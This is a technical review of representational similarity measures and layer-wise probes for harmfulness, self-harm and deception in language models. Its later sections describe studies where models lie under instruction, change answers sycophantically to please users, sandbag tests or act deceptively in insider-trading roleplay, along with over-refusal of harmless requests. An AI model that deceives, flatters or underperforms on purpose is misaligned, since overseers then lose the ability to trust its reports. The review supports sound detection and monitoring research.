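Let X be a table of hidden states with one row per text and one column per dimension. Let Y be a second table for the same texts, possibly with a different number of columns. The researcher first subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column.

Linear CKA, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define it, turns each table into a square table of similarities. The entry for two texts is the inner product of their rows, which is large if both texts lie far from the overall average in the same direction. The next step is to multiply the two square tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the size of both tables:

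CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine between two similarity tables and ranges from 0 to 1.

RSA uses distances instead of inner products. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, describe the usual procedure, which is to compute the distance between every pair of texts in each set, list each pair once, and correlate the two lists by rank. The definition doesn't specify which distance or type of correlation to use, so two papers may report different measures under the name RSA. With rank correlation, RSA is 1 whenever the two sets' distances are in the same order, even if one set's distances are a distorted version of the other's. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that such a distortion can still change CKA.

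Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets remain after the best possible rotation of one onto the other. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give the formula for the squared distance, which in the notation used here is:

Procrustes distance² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Ding and colleagues first scale both sets to a Frobenius norm of 1, which keeps the result between 0 and 2.

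With this scaling, none of the three scores changes when all hidden states double in length or when the axes rotate. Norm growth across layers therefore does not affect them, although it inflates Euclidean distance. Stretching a single axis changes all three.

### Layers, training runs and labels

Researchers often compute CKA for every pair of layers and look for blocks of similar layers. Kornblith and colleagues did this for image networks in which they had repeated the layers up to eight times. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so both measures indicated that the later layers added little. Comparing layers this way can show where the representation as a whole changes, but not which concepts the change involves.

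Even blocks of similar layers can mislead. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found blocks of very similar late layers in very wide or deep networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work traced this similarity to a few dominant data points.

CKA can also compare one model before and after further training. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) uses it to study how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, and Davari and colleagues report that such comparisons located the change in the deeper layers. The same procedure would work for a language model before and after safety training. The layer with the lowest score would be the one where training rearranged the representations of the texts most. But safety training also changes tone and format, so a low score would not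 show that the change concerned harm. Separate scores for harmful and harmless requests would be more informative, since a change in format should affect both.

A researcher can also use CKA to compare the same model under two conditions. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) runs language models with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and counts the share of layers whose average CKA between the two conditions falls below 0.95. If the system prompt added the same vector to every hidden state at a layer, subtracting the column averages would remove that vector, and CKA would be exactly 1. Zhao and colleagues made models refuse harmless instructions by steering, adding the same direction to every text, and CKA at that layer would not have detected the change.

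To produce a layer profile for a named concept, a similarity score must compare hidden states with labels for that concept. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) uses CKA, alongside linear classifiers, to compare each layer of several speech models with labels for the speech sound being spoken.

### CKA against the labels of a contrast set

When the two classes are the same size, the formula reduces to quantities from the previous section. The labels form a single column y, with +1 for each of the n/2 harmful texts and −1 for each of the n/2 harmless texts. The similarity table of the labels has +1 for every pair from the same class and −1 for every other pair. CKA measures how closely the inner products of the hidden states follow this pattern.

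The calculation has three parts:

- Xᵀy is the sum of the harmful hidden states minus the sum of the harmless ones, which equals (n/2)δ, where δ is the mean difference. Its squared length is n²‖δ‖²/4.
- XᵀX equals nT, where T = Σ + ¼δδᵀ is the total covariance.
- yᵀy equals n.

Putting these into the definition gives:

CKA(X, y) = (n²‖δ‖²/4) / (n‖T‖ · n) = ‖δ‖² / (4‖T‖)

The other two scores simplify as well. The squared Procrustes distance becomes 2 − ‖δ‖/√(tr T), which always ranks layers in the same order as the distance over total spread. RSA with rank correlation depends only on how often a pair of texts from different classes is farther apart than a pair from the same class. These are the results for the hypothetical three-layer model of the previous section:

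| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the labels | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Squared Procrustes distance to the labels (lower is closer) | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.83 |
| Pairs from different classes farther apart (RSA, Euclidean) | 61% | 57% | 51% |
| Best probe accuracy | 76% | 69% | 99% |

Layer 3 is the most separable layer, but it ranks last on all three scores. All three depend on the raw size of the gap relative to the scatter, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the ranking.

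### Why high-variance directions dominate

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, second most and so on. Against labels, their formula becomes

CKA(X, y) = Σ λᵢ rᵢ² / √(Σ λᵢ²)

where λᵢ is the variance along component i, and rᵢ is the correlation between the texts' positions on that component and their labels. At layer 3, the component that separates the classes has a squared correlation of 0.86 with the labels, but its variance is only 0.29. It contributes 0.25 to the numerator. The other component has a variance of 36 and nothing to do with the concept, but it sets the denominator.

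Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain the same behaviour through decoding. They imagine assigning random target values to the texts and fitting the best linear readout of those values from each set of hidden states, with a penalty on large weights. CKA is the average agreement between the two readouts over all such targets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because the average covers every way of labelling the texts, two layers can agree well on average and still differ on a particular labelling, such as "harmful versus harmless". They also give a version for a single fixed target and suggest that it may suit hypothesis-driven comparisons, which include most localization claims.

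The penalty also affects the score. With the penalty that corresponds to CKA, the best readout of a class label is a multiple of the difference between the class means, and the score depends on the readout's magnitude rather than its accuracy. A layer that separates the classes cleanly but by a small gap therefore gets a low score.

The same framework yields canonical correlation analysis (CCA) if the penalty is on the variance of the readout instead of its weights. CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each set, along which the texts' positions correlate most strongly. The best readout of a class label is then the Fisher discriminant, and stretching an axis has no effect. Rescaling also corrects CKA's ranking in the three-layer example. Dividing each dimension by its within-class standard deviation changes the scores to 0.28, 0.16 and 0.85, which puts layer 3 first.

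On real hidden states, this repair has the same problem as Mahalanobis distance, which is too little data. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unaffected by stretching and other invertible linear changes gives the same result for all representations with at least as many dimensions as texts, provided the texts' hidden states are linearly independent. With 400 texts and 4,096 dimensions, every layer would get the same score. CKA avoids this because it keeps information about scale, but this also means a few large directions can dominate it.

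### How a few texts can move the score

Davari and colleagues studied what happens to the CKA between two identical copies of a set of hidden states when some of the texts in one copy move a distance c in a fixed direction. As c grows, the CKA approaches a limit that depends on how many texts stayed in place and where those texts lie. If the harmful half of a balanced contrast set moves and the harmless half stays, the limit is ‖δ‖²/(4‖T‖), which is the CKA of the original hidden states with the labels. For layer 3 of the example, this limit is 0.007.

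Such a move doesn't necessarily affect the model. If the direction is parallel to the boundary between the classes, the same linear classifier still separates them with the same margins. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction, that layer's output doesn't change either. This matters when comparing a model before and after safety training, which could plausibly push the representations of harmful requests along some new direction. CKA would then fall sharply, but we couldn't tell from the drop alone whether later layers use the shift.

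A single text is enough. For one outlier among n texts, the limit is

(‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √(effective dimension) / (n − 1)

where x is the outlier's original position relative to the overall average, and the effective dimension is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. With 1,000 texts, an effective dimension of 25 and an outlier that started at a typical distance, CKA between the two otherwise identical sets drops to about 0.005. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that moving one example did bring the score almost to zero in Davari and colleagues' experiments. They also developed an optimization procedure that pushes CKA up or down with little change in a network's behaviour.

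Noise and small samples cause further errors. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong, irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical sets can reduce CKA to the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of signal dimensions and P is the number of examples. With k = 10 and P = 1,000, that is about 0.1.

Too few texts can also inflate the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when dimensions outnumber samples. Each text then resembles only itself, so both similarity tables are nearly diagonal and look alike. When a layer is compared with labels, the same effect produces a minimum score of about 1/√n, which for 400 texts is 0.05, seven times the true score of layer 3. Debiased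 versions of CKA exist, and *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* uses an unbiased estimator for the components of CKA. Even so, in a test on images, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most variants of CKA stabilized only at about 10,000 samples, far more than a contrast set of a few hundred texts.

### Tests against a known answer

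The mathematical weaknesses of similarity scores might rarely matter in practice. To check this, Ding and colleagues proposed comparing the scores with differences in what networks can do. A good score should change when a network is altered in ways that affect its function and stay nearly constant otherwise.

They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with the smallest, and tracked how well a probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews. A deletion counted as detected once it changed the similarity score more than retraining the network from a different random start did. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were gone, when probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Procrustes distance detected it after about 85% were gone, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, after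 about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. But PWCCA was too sensitive to the random start. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random start as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

Ding and colleagues then turned the idea into a benchmark. For many representations, they correlated each score's distance from a reference representation with the difference in accuracy. These are the rank correlations for the language models, where 1 would be perfect:

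| What varied | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random seed of fine-tuning | Unfamiliar sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds of all training | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

CKA did best when the representations came from different layers and worst of the three when the change affected low-variance directions. Both results fit the formulas. None of the scores tracked accuracy well in the last row.

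*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs, using six tests. Two compare similarity scores with differences in the networks' accuracy or individual outputs. The other four rely on a known difference in how the networks were built or trained, or on the order of their layers. In one of these, some networks learn from data with an artificial shortcut that gives away the correct label, and the score has to separate networks that rely on the shortcut to different degrees.

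Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and no measure was best everywhere. Even for language, CKA's results were mixed. For BERT on film reviews, its correlation with the distance between layers was 0.96, but its correlation with differences in output probabilities was 0.48. On the shortcut test it scored only 0.38 on a scale up to 1, while the best measures, which compare each text's nearest neighbours, reached 0.64. That test comes closest to a localization claim because it concerns the use of one feature. On images, CKA had a perfect score on the same test with a ResNet-18 network. All the tests except the one on layer order use only the final layer, so *ReSi* offers little guidance on which score to trust in the middle of a model.

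Khaous and Wisniewski compared RSA, CKA and Procrustes using an unusually solid reference, the positions of vowels relative to one another. These positions can be computed from two resonant frequencies of the voice, without a neural network. They measured how well 27 representations of speech in 15 languages reproduced this arrangement. Sixteen were trained models or conventional sound features. The other 11 were controls: nine untrained networks and an image model run at two frame rates.

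| Rank correlation between two scores' orderings | All 27 | Without controls | Without controls, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Much of the agreement in the first column arises because trained models are easy to distinguish from controls. Neighbouring layers of a language model are probably much harder to rank than a trained and an untrained network, so agreement on the exact peak of a layer profile is likely to be below 0.97.

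The choice of vowels mattered even more than the choice of score. Pre-trained models beat conventional sound features by 0.0545 in the RSA score for English. When Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew five of the 28 English vowel categories at random, this lead differed by 0.146 on average between two draws. Picking each model's best layer also inflated the results, accounting for 46% of the typical reported lead over features with only one layer. Reporting the peak of a CKA profile involves the same kind of selection, in addition to the choice of contrast set.

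### What defenders of CKA can fairly claim

The best evidence for CKA comes from the task Kornblith and colleagues designed it for. They trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer architecture from different random starts and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% to 15.1% for the variants of CCA. CKA's advantage was much smaller in transformers, where all the measures had some success at matching layers.

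Defenders can also argue that giving weight to large directions is reasonable. Kornblith and colleagues point out that networks trained from different initializations develop similar large principal components, and that in simple settings training picks up high-variance directions first. *POUR* (2025), which uses CKA to check whether a network has forgotten a class of data, proves that mildly stretching the axes changes the score only slightly. The proof covers small distortions but not layer 3, where one standard deviation is 30 times the other.

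Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, go further and argue that the choice of score hardly matters for networks that solve sufficiently hard tasks. They prove that when two such networks have no unnecessary parts and match up to a linear map in adjacent layers, their individual units must match as well. If real models meet these conditions, comparisons between whole networks may depend less on the score than the benchmarks suggest. The theorem does not cover comparisons between a layer and a concept's labels, because the labels aren't a network that solves a task.

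For labels, a more modest guarantee follows from the formula. The variance along the mean difference cannot exceed ‖T‖. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the previous section, a CKA of c with the labels of two balanced classes therefore implies

best accuracy ≥ Φ(√(c / (1 − c)))

A true score of 0.5 guarantees that some linear probe reaches at least 84%, and a score of 0.8 guarantees about 98%. At layer 2, where the score is 0.20, the best probe reaches exactly the guaranteed minimum of 69%. At layer 3, the guaranteed minimum is only 53%, but the best probe reaches 99%. A high CKA with the labels is therefore good evidence that the concept is readable at a layer, but a low CKA is no evidence that it isn't.

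## Layer profiles of harmfulness and deception measured from activations alone

Many claims about which layers represent harmfulness or deception come from layer profiles of hidden states alone. The layer found depends on the measure and on the rule for picking a layer from the profile.

### Safety layers and the attempt to replicate them

The paper that proposed "safety layers", a short block of adjacent middle layers, located them in two stages. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) repeated both stages on the chat models Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini.

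The first stage uses only hidden states from 100 ordinary and 100 harmful questions. At every layer, it compares the average cosine similarity between pairs of ordinary questions with the average for pairs of one ordinary and one harmful question. The two averages are close in the first few layers and separate in the middle layers, and later the gap levels off. The layers where the gap widens serve as a first estimate of the safety layers.

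The second stage sets the exact boundaries by changing the model. It multiplies all the weights in a candidate block of layers by a constant and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?" If the constant is above 1, adding another safety layer to the block should produce more refusals, and adding any other layer should produce fewer. The upper boundary is therefore the layer where refusals peak.

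The first stage replicated well. Nine new sets of harmful questions gave curves with the same three phases at about the same depths. The second stage did not replicate. The original code for detecting refusals was unavailable, so Li and colleagues used keywords and a GPT-4 judge that agreed closely with a human rater. Neither method reproduced the reported number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2. With two other sets of harmless questions, the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2 and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3. Both models have 32 layers, so these peaks hardly narrow down the boundary. Gemma's curve on the original questions was too smooth to indicate any particular layer.

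The cosine curve is reproducible, but the exact block of layers is not. Even the curve's reproducibility was tested only for changes to the harmful half of the contrast set, because all ten runs used the same ordinary questions.

A reproducible curve can also measure the wrong thing. Rescale every hidden state to length 1, and let m₀ and m₁ be the averages for ordinary and harmful questions. The average cosine over random pairs is then the inner product of the corresponding averages, so the gap between the two curves is

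gap = m₀ · m₀ − m₀ · m₁ = m₀ · (m₀ − m₁)

The gap between the curves measures only the part of the mean difference that lies along m₀. If m₀ = (0.9, 0) and m₁ = (0.9, 0.3), the gap is zero, yet a probe along the second dimension might separate the questions perfectly. Layers where the curves overlap may therefore already distinguish harmful from ordinary questions.

Probe results fit this possibility. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, probes trained and tested on 100 malicious and 100 benign prompts reached high accuracy across various layers of three models from different families. The paper summarizes each probe curve by the area under it, which measures overall separability but doesn't give a location in the network.

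### How much safety regions overlap

Li and colleagues also tested methods that look for safety in a model's weights rather than its layers. Two methods score individual weights, one scores neurons (here, rows or columns of a weight matrix), and one scores the small add-on matrices used in LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. With each method, the team found one region for each of ten sets of harmful prompts. They then divided the number of components common to all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one, so identical regions would score 1.

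The overlap for weights and neurons ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, depending on the method, model and region size. For LoRA matrices, it was 0.39 and 0.45 in two models but only 0.01 in Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues call this low to moderate overlap and conclude that the methods don't find a stable region.

The score is strict, however, because a component counts as shared only if it appears in all ten regions. If the regions are equally large, a score of 0.28 means that between 30% and 80% of each region is common to all ten, depending on how much the remaining parts overlap. Small regions chosen at random would share almost nothing, so the methods do find recurring components, but much of what recurs isn't specific to safety. After the team removed components that also mattered for ordinary requests, the scores for weights and neurons fell to between 0.14 and 0.37.

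Replicating a layer profile on new samples from the same dataset is a weak test of whether a location is general. Li and colleagues used ten prompt sets, nine of them from the same source. When they added the sets one at a time for the neuron method in Llama-3-8B, the overlap seemed to settle, and the last set from that source lowered it by only 3%. When they reversed the order and added the original paper's set last, that set lowered the overlap by 24%.

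### A mean gap and a probe on the same posts

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) computed two measures on the same hidden states in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*. They ran four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on two datasets of 400 and 600 social-media posts, with and without self-harm content.

At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state and measured its AUROC on held-out posts. They also projected the posts' hidden states onto the difference between the two class means and computed Cohen's d, the gap between the classes' average projections divided by the standard deviation within the classes. This equals the signal-to-noise ratio of a probe that points along the mean difference.

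In Llama 3.2-3B, on the larger dataset, d peaked at layer 14 of 28, but the probe's AUROC kept rising until layer 27. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that directions in the middle of the network may be strong but not yet sufficient for accurate classification.

This disagreement is small, and the paper reports it only for this one model and dataset. The value of d was 2.20 at layer 14 and 2.08 at layer 27. If the projections follow bell curves, these values correspond to AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.929 along the mean difference. That gap of 0.011 is no larger than the standard deviation of the probe's AUROC across test folds, so the peak could easily have been at another layer with a different sample of posts.

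Another disagreement, between the models, is much larger. These are the results on the same dataset at each model's best probe layer, with the last column calculated from d:

| Model | Best probe layer | Probe AUROC | Cohen's d along the mean difference | AUROC implied by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27 of 28 | 0.923 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16 of 16 | 0.952 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 27 of 28 | 0.972 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
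| Gemma-3-4B | 34 of 34 | 0.969 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

Gemma represents self-harm about as clearly as the larger Llama model when measured by probe AUROC, but it is far behind all the other models when measured by d. A linear probe is a single direction, and it separates the posts very well in Gemma, so the low d doesn't support Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros's interpretation that Gemma's signal is spread over the activation space rather than concentrated in one direction. The best direction is not the mean difference, probably because Gemma's hidden states vary widely along the mean difference for reasons unrelated to self-harm. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this variation.

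The authors also conclude that information about self-harm "crystallizes" in the last 3% to 7% of the network. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, the highest AUROC was at the last or second-to-last layer. But a maximum there shows only that AUROC had not clearly begun to fall, not that the information was missing in earlier layers.

The mean-difference direction also changes with depth. The average cosine similarity was 0.76 to 0.92 between directions from adjacent layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between those from the first and last thirds of the network. A layer profile therefore compares the strength of different directions, so "self-harm at layer 14" and "self-harm at layer 27" may not refer to the same feature.

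### Hate speech and the limits of distance ratios

A distance measure can also make a model appear not to represent a concept. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared 100 hateful and 100 other tweets about the 2020 US election in GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens at the final layer, so the study has no layer profile. Their first measure was the average cosine distance between tweets of different classes divided by the average distance between tweets of the same class.

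The ratio was 1.012 in both models, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare, it was above 1.4. Ponde and colleagues then checked whether the two classes of tweets differed in covariance even though their averages nearly coincided. They compared the difference between the covariance matrices with the differences they got after shuffling the labels. The difference with the true labels was larger than expected by chance in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025), but not in BERT (p = 0.13).

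They conclude that neither the location nor the shape of the two clouds carries a reliable signal, but add that classification may still be possible without clear separation. A simple calculation supports this caveat. Suppose both clouds scatter equally in k directions, and the mean difference lies within those directions. A ratio of 1.012 then implies a Mahalanobis distance of about √(0.024k), so the best linear probe would be 65% accurate with 25 directions and 99% accurate with 1,000. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires a probe. The covariance test isn't enough, because a linear probe can succeed even when the two covariances are identical.

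The labels may be part of the problem too. Some of the published examples of hateful tweets are merely rude or partisan, and people often disagree about whether such tweets are hateful.

### Three ways to read the same layers

In a larger study, *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared three ways of scoring the same hidden states. They used nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, and safe and unsafe prompts from seven benchmarks. At each layer, the first score compared the last token's distances to the average of the safe prompts and the average of the unsafe ones. The second compared its distances to the eight nearest safe and the eight nearest unsafe training prompts. The third was the output of a linear probe. For each kind of score, a small classifier then combined the values from all layers.

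| Score | AUROC on new prompts from the same benchmarks | AUROC on three hard benchmarks, each left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class averages | 0.883 | 0.837 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.789 |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.825 |

Distance to the class averages was clearly the worst of the three on familiar benchmarks but the best on unfamiliar ones. Sim and Park traced the reversal to the late layers. Between the training benchmarks and the hard benchmarks left out of training, the standardized gap between safe and unsafe prompts fell from 2.80 to 0.85 for the linear probe, but only from 1.05 to 0.96 for the class averages. The probe had evidently learned differences specific to its training benchmarks.

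According to the theory, the Fisher discriminant outperforms the mean difference, but only on the distribution used to estimate the means and covariance. A probe's layer profile therefore shows where the probe can distinguish the two sides of a particular contrast set, and the peak may move with harder or unfamiliar examples.

### Reading an answer under instructions to lie

Deception can be measured by contrasting two instructions or two answers, and these contrasts may locate different things. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label factual statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. They used a neutral prompt, a prompt to be honest, and a prompt to be dishonest and assess the statement incorrectly. The models mostly followed these instructions.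 On simple affirmative statements, Llama was right 97% of the time under the honest prompt and 10% under the dishonest one.

Long and colleagues trained probes on the last token before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "True" or "False". Under all three prompts, accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and near layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. When they tested the probes on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on open-domain claims, Llama's peak moved to layer 16.

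They also compared the prompts with each other by averaging the sparse autoencoder features of the hidden states under each prompt and measuring how far the averages differed. For statements about cities, the honest and dishonest prompts diverged most sharply around layers 10 to 15 of Llama, while the honest and neutral prompts stayed much closer together. Some of the divergence may come from the wording of the instructions, but the neutral prompt is also worded differently from the honest one, so wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

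A third method, plotting the hidden states along their two directions of greatest variance, separated true statements from false ones only on simple data. For statements about cities, the two groups began to separate at layer 8 and were almost linearly separable by layer 14. For open-domain claims, the groups overlapped at every layer. The probes could still partly distinguish them, so the high-variance directions obscured a real difference, as they did with CKA.

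Long and colleagues infer from their probes that the model preserves the facts when told to lie, and that later layers turn them into the wrong answer. They say their probes can't prove this causally.

There is also a problem that doesn't depend on causality. When a model lies consistently, it answers "False" to true statements and "True" to false ones. A probe for the answer is then a probe for the truth with its sign reversed. High accuracy at layer 14 is compatible with two accounts:

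- The hidden state contains the truth, and later layers reverse it.
- The hidden state already contains the planned lie.

Training a probe under the honest prompt and testing it under the dishonest one could distinguish the two accounts. The first is right if the probe still tracks the truth, and the second if it tracks the answer. Long and colleagues write that a single boundary predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. Taken literally, this favours the second account over their own, because the reversal would have happened by layer 14. But they describe training a separate probe for each prompt, and high accuracy would then fit both accounts.

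### From a curve to a layer

Researchers use several rules to turn a curve into a location:

- The peak is the layer with the highest value.
- The first crossing is the first layer where the curve exceeds a threshold.
- The steepest rise is the layer with the largest increase over the one before.
- The centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by the height of the curve.

Suppose the Mahalanobis distances at eight layers are 0.2, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5.0, 5.2 and 4.8. The formula Φ(D/√2) converts them into the best possible AUROCs. The two curves contain the same information and put the layers in the same order, but most of the rules give different answers:

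| Rule | Layer according to D | Layer according to AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 7 | 7 |
| First crossing, halfway from no information to the maximum | 5 | 3 |
| Steepest rise | 6 | 3 |
| Centre of gravity, after subtracting the no-information value | 5.9 | 5.4 |

Converting D into AUROC preserves the ranking of the layers, so the peak stays at the same layer. The locations given by the other rules depend on the scale. They move to earlier layers because, as D increases, AUROC rises quickly at first and then flattens as it approaches 1.

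The peak has a different weakness, because a curve can have several. Henry found an average of 2.2 separate regions of high separation per concept and model across 35 models. In GPT-2-XL, for example, negation had two regions, with peaks at layers 13 and 19. Henry scores regions by how far the peak stands out, how concentrated the variance is and how wide the region is. The two regions scored 0.44 and 0.41, so a small change in the formula could move the layer assigned to negation by six. None of his seven concepts was harmfulness or deception, but nothing suggests that those would behave more simply.

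Whether a general pattern appears can depend on which peak is used. Henry asked whether concepts appear in the same order in 29 models. The median rank correlation with the average order was 0.43 when he used the tallest peak for each concept, but 0.05 when he used the region with the highest score. He reports the second result as the main one and withdraws the stronger claim he made in the paper's first version.

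The contrast set also affects where the peaks appear. Henry cites a follow-up test on four models that replaced the original texts, all written by one language model, with texts from 14 models. The peaks moved by a median of 9.4% of network depth, or about three layers in a 32-layer model. Human raters also found that none of the ten sampled text pairs for "moral valence" was a clean contrast. The pairs compared moral texts with immoral ones, instead of texts with and without a moral judgment, so a curve based on them can locate a different concept even if it looks clean.

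Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, record the first layer at which a harmfulness score crosses a threshold. At each layer, they compute a Fisher discriminant, with shrinkage, between harmful and safe prompts. The score is the cosine between this discriminant and the last token's hidden state. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the score rose with depth for harmful prompts and stayed flat or fluctuated for benign ones. It first crossed the threshold at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and about layer 19 for social stereotypes.

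The early onset for jailbreaks could reflect their conspicuous style, such as elaborate role-play, rather than early recognition of harmful intent. Classes can also be easy to separate even when their cosines are near zero. If harmful prompts have cosines around 0.02 and benign ones around −0.02, with very little scatter, a probe can separate them perfectly long before either group reaches the threshold. The cosine also rises if the harm direction simply makes up a larger share of the hidden state.

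It is also unclear how much the onset helps detection once the height of the curve is known. Mohammad and Bayazıt report that the onset, curvature and steadiness of the rise each contribute to detection. Sim and Park found that features based on the shape of the curves, including the first crossing, added almost nothing to features based on their level. The level features alone had an AUROC of 0.954, the shape features alone had 0.851, and all the features together had 0.955.

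Reporting the first layer where a curve crosses a threshold is easier to defend when the curve shows a probe's accuracy on held-out texts. It then supports a limited claim, such as "a linear probe can separate these two sets of prompts with 90% accuracy from layer 10 onwards". That claim is useful to someone installing a monitor, but it doesn't show that earlier layers lack the concept or that layer 10 is a good place to intervene.

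### Flat curves

All of these rules return a layer even when the curve is flat. For example, the centre of gravity of a flat curve over 32 layers is 16.5, which a reader might mistake for evidence that the concept sits in the middle of the network.

Sampling error alone can produce a peak. For 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts and a true AUROC of 0.95, the standard error is about 0.015. If all 32 layers had this same true value and their errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.03 too high on average, and each layer would be equally likely to come first. In practice, the layers are tested on the same texts, so their errors are similar and the best layer's lead is smaller, but its position would still give no information about the model.

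Sim and Park's results suggest that curves for harmful prompts are often quite flat in the later layers. They chose the best layer for each model on validation data and tested it on new prompts. The chosen layers had an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.933 for the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, both layers scored 0.947. The chosen layer's largest advantage was 0.015, in two Gemma models. On the three hardest benchmarks, it did slightly worse than the last layer in two of the nine models.

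A more informative report would list every layer whose score is within sampling error of the best, and show how that range changes when the researcher resamples the texts. For self-harm in Llama 3.2-3B, a range based on the mean gap would probably include both layer 14 and layer 27. Most of the apparent disagreement with the probe would then disappear, and the researcher could no longer claim that the mean gap had identified a particular layer.

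## Tests on new and harder data

Most of the layer profiles above come from probes tested on texts from the same source as their training texts, with the same topics, wording and format. On such texts, many layers score almost equally well. Testing on new sources and harder examples can reveal differences between these layers, and can show that a probe was detecting something other than the concept.

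### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes for truth carry over from one domain to another. It uses five types of statement: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical, where the task is to judge whether an action is wrong. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and the researchers filtered them by hand. The 4,000 ethical examples come from an existing benchmark.

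They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first found out what the model believed by asking it science questions without context. Then they repeated the questions with an invented biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A response counts as a lie if the model changed its original answer to agree with the user. It counts as honest if the user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish lies from honest responses by detecting agreement.

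In the expectation-inverted set, the researchers prompt the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements break this instruction, and the researchers label them as lies. Three further sets contain the model's own answers in situations that encourage deception: roleplay, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

In the main model, Llama-3.3-70B, the team chose layer 33 because probes there transferred best between the types of truth. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and probes for the five types of truth also worked well on one another's domains. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The labels in the expectation-inverted set are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that still tracked literal truth would have scored close to 0. A score near chance suggests that the instruction to be dishonest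 disturbs the signal these probes use.

A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on a single domain fails to find them.

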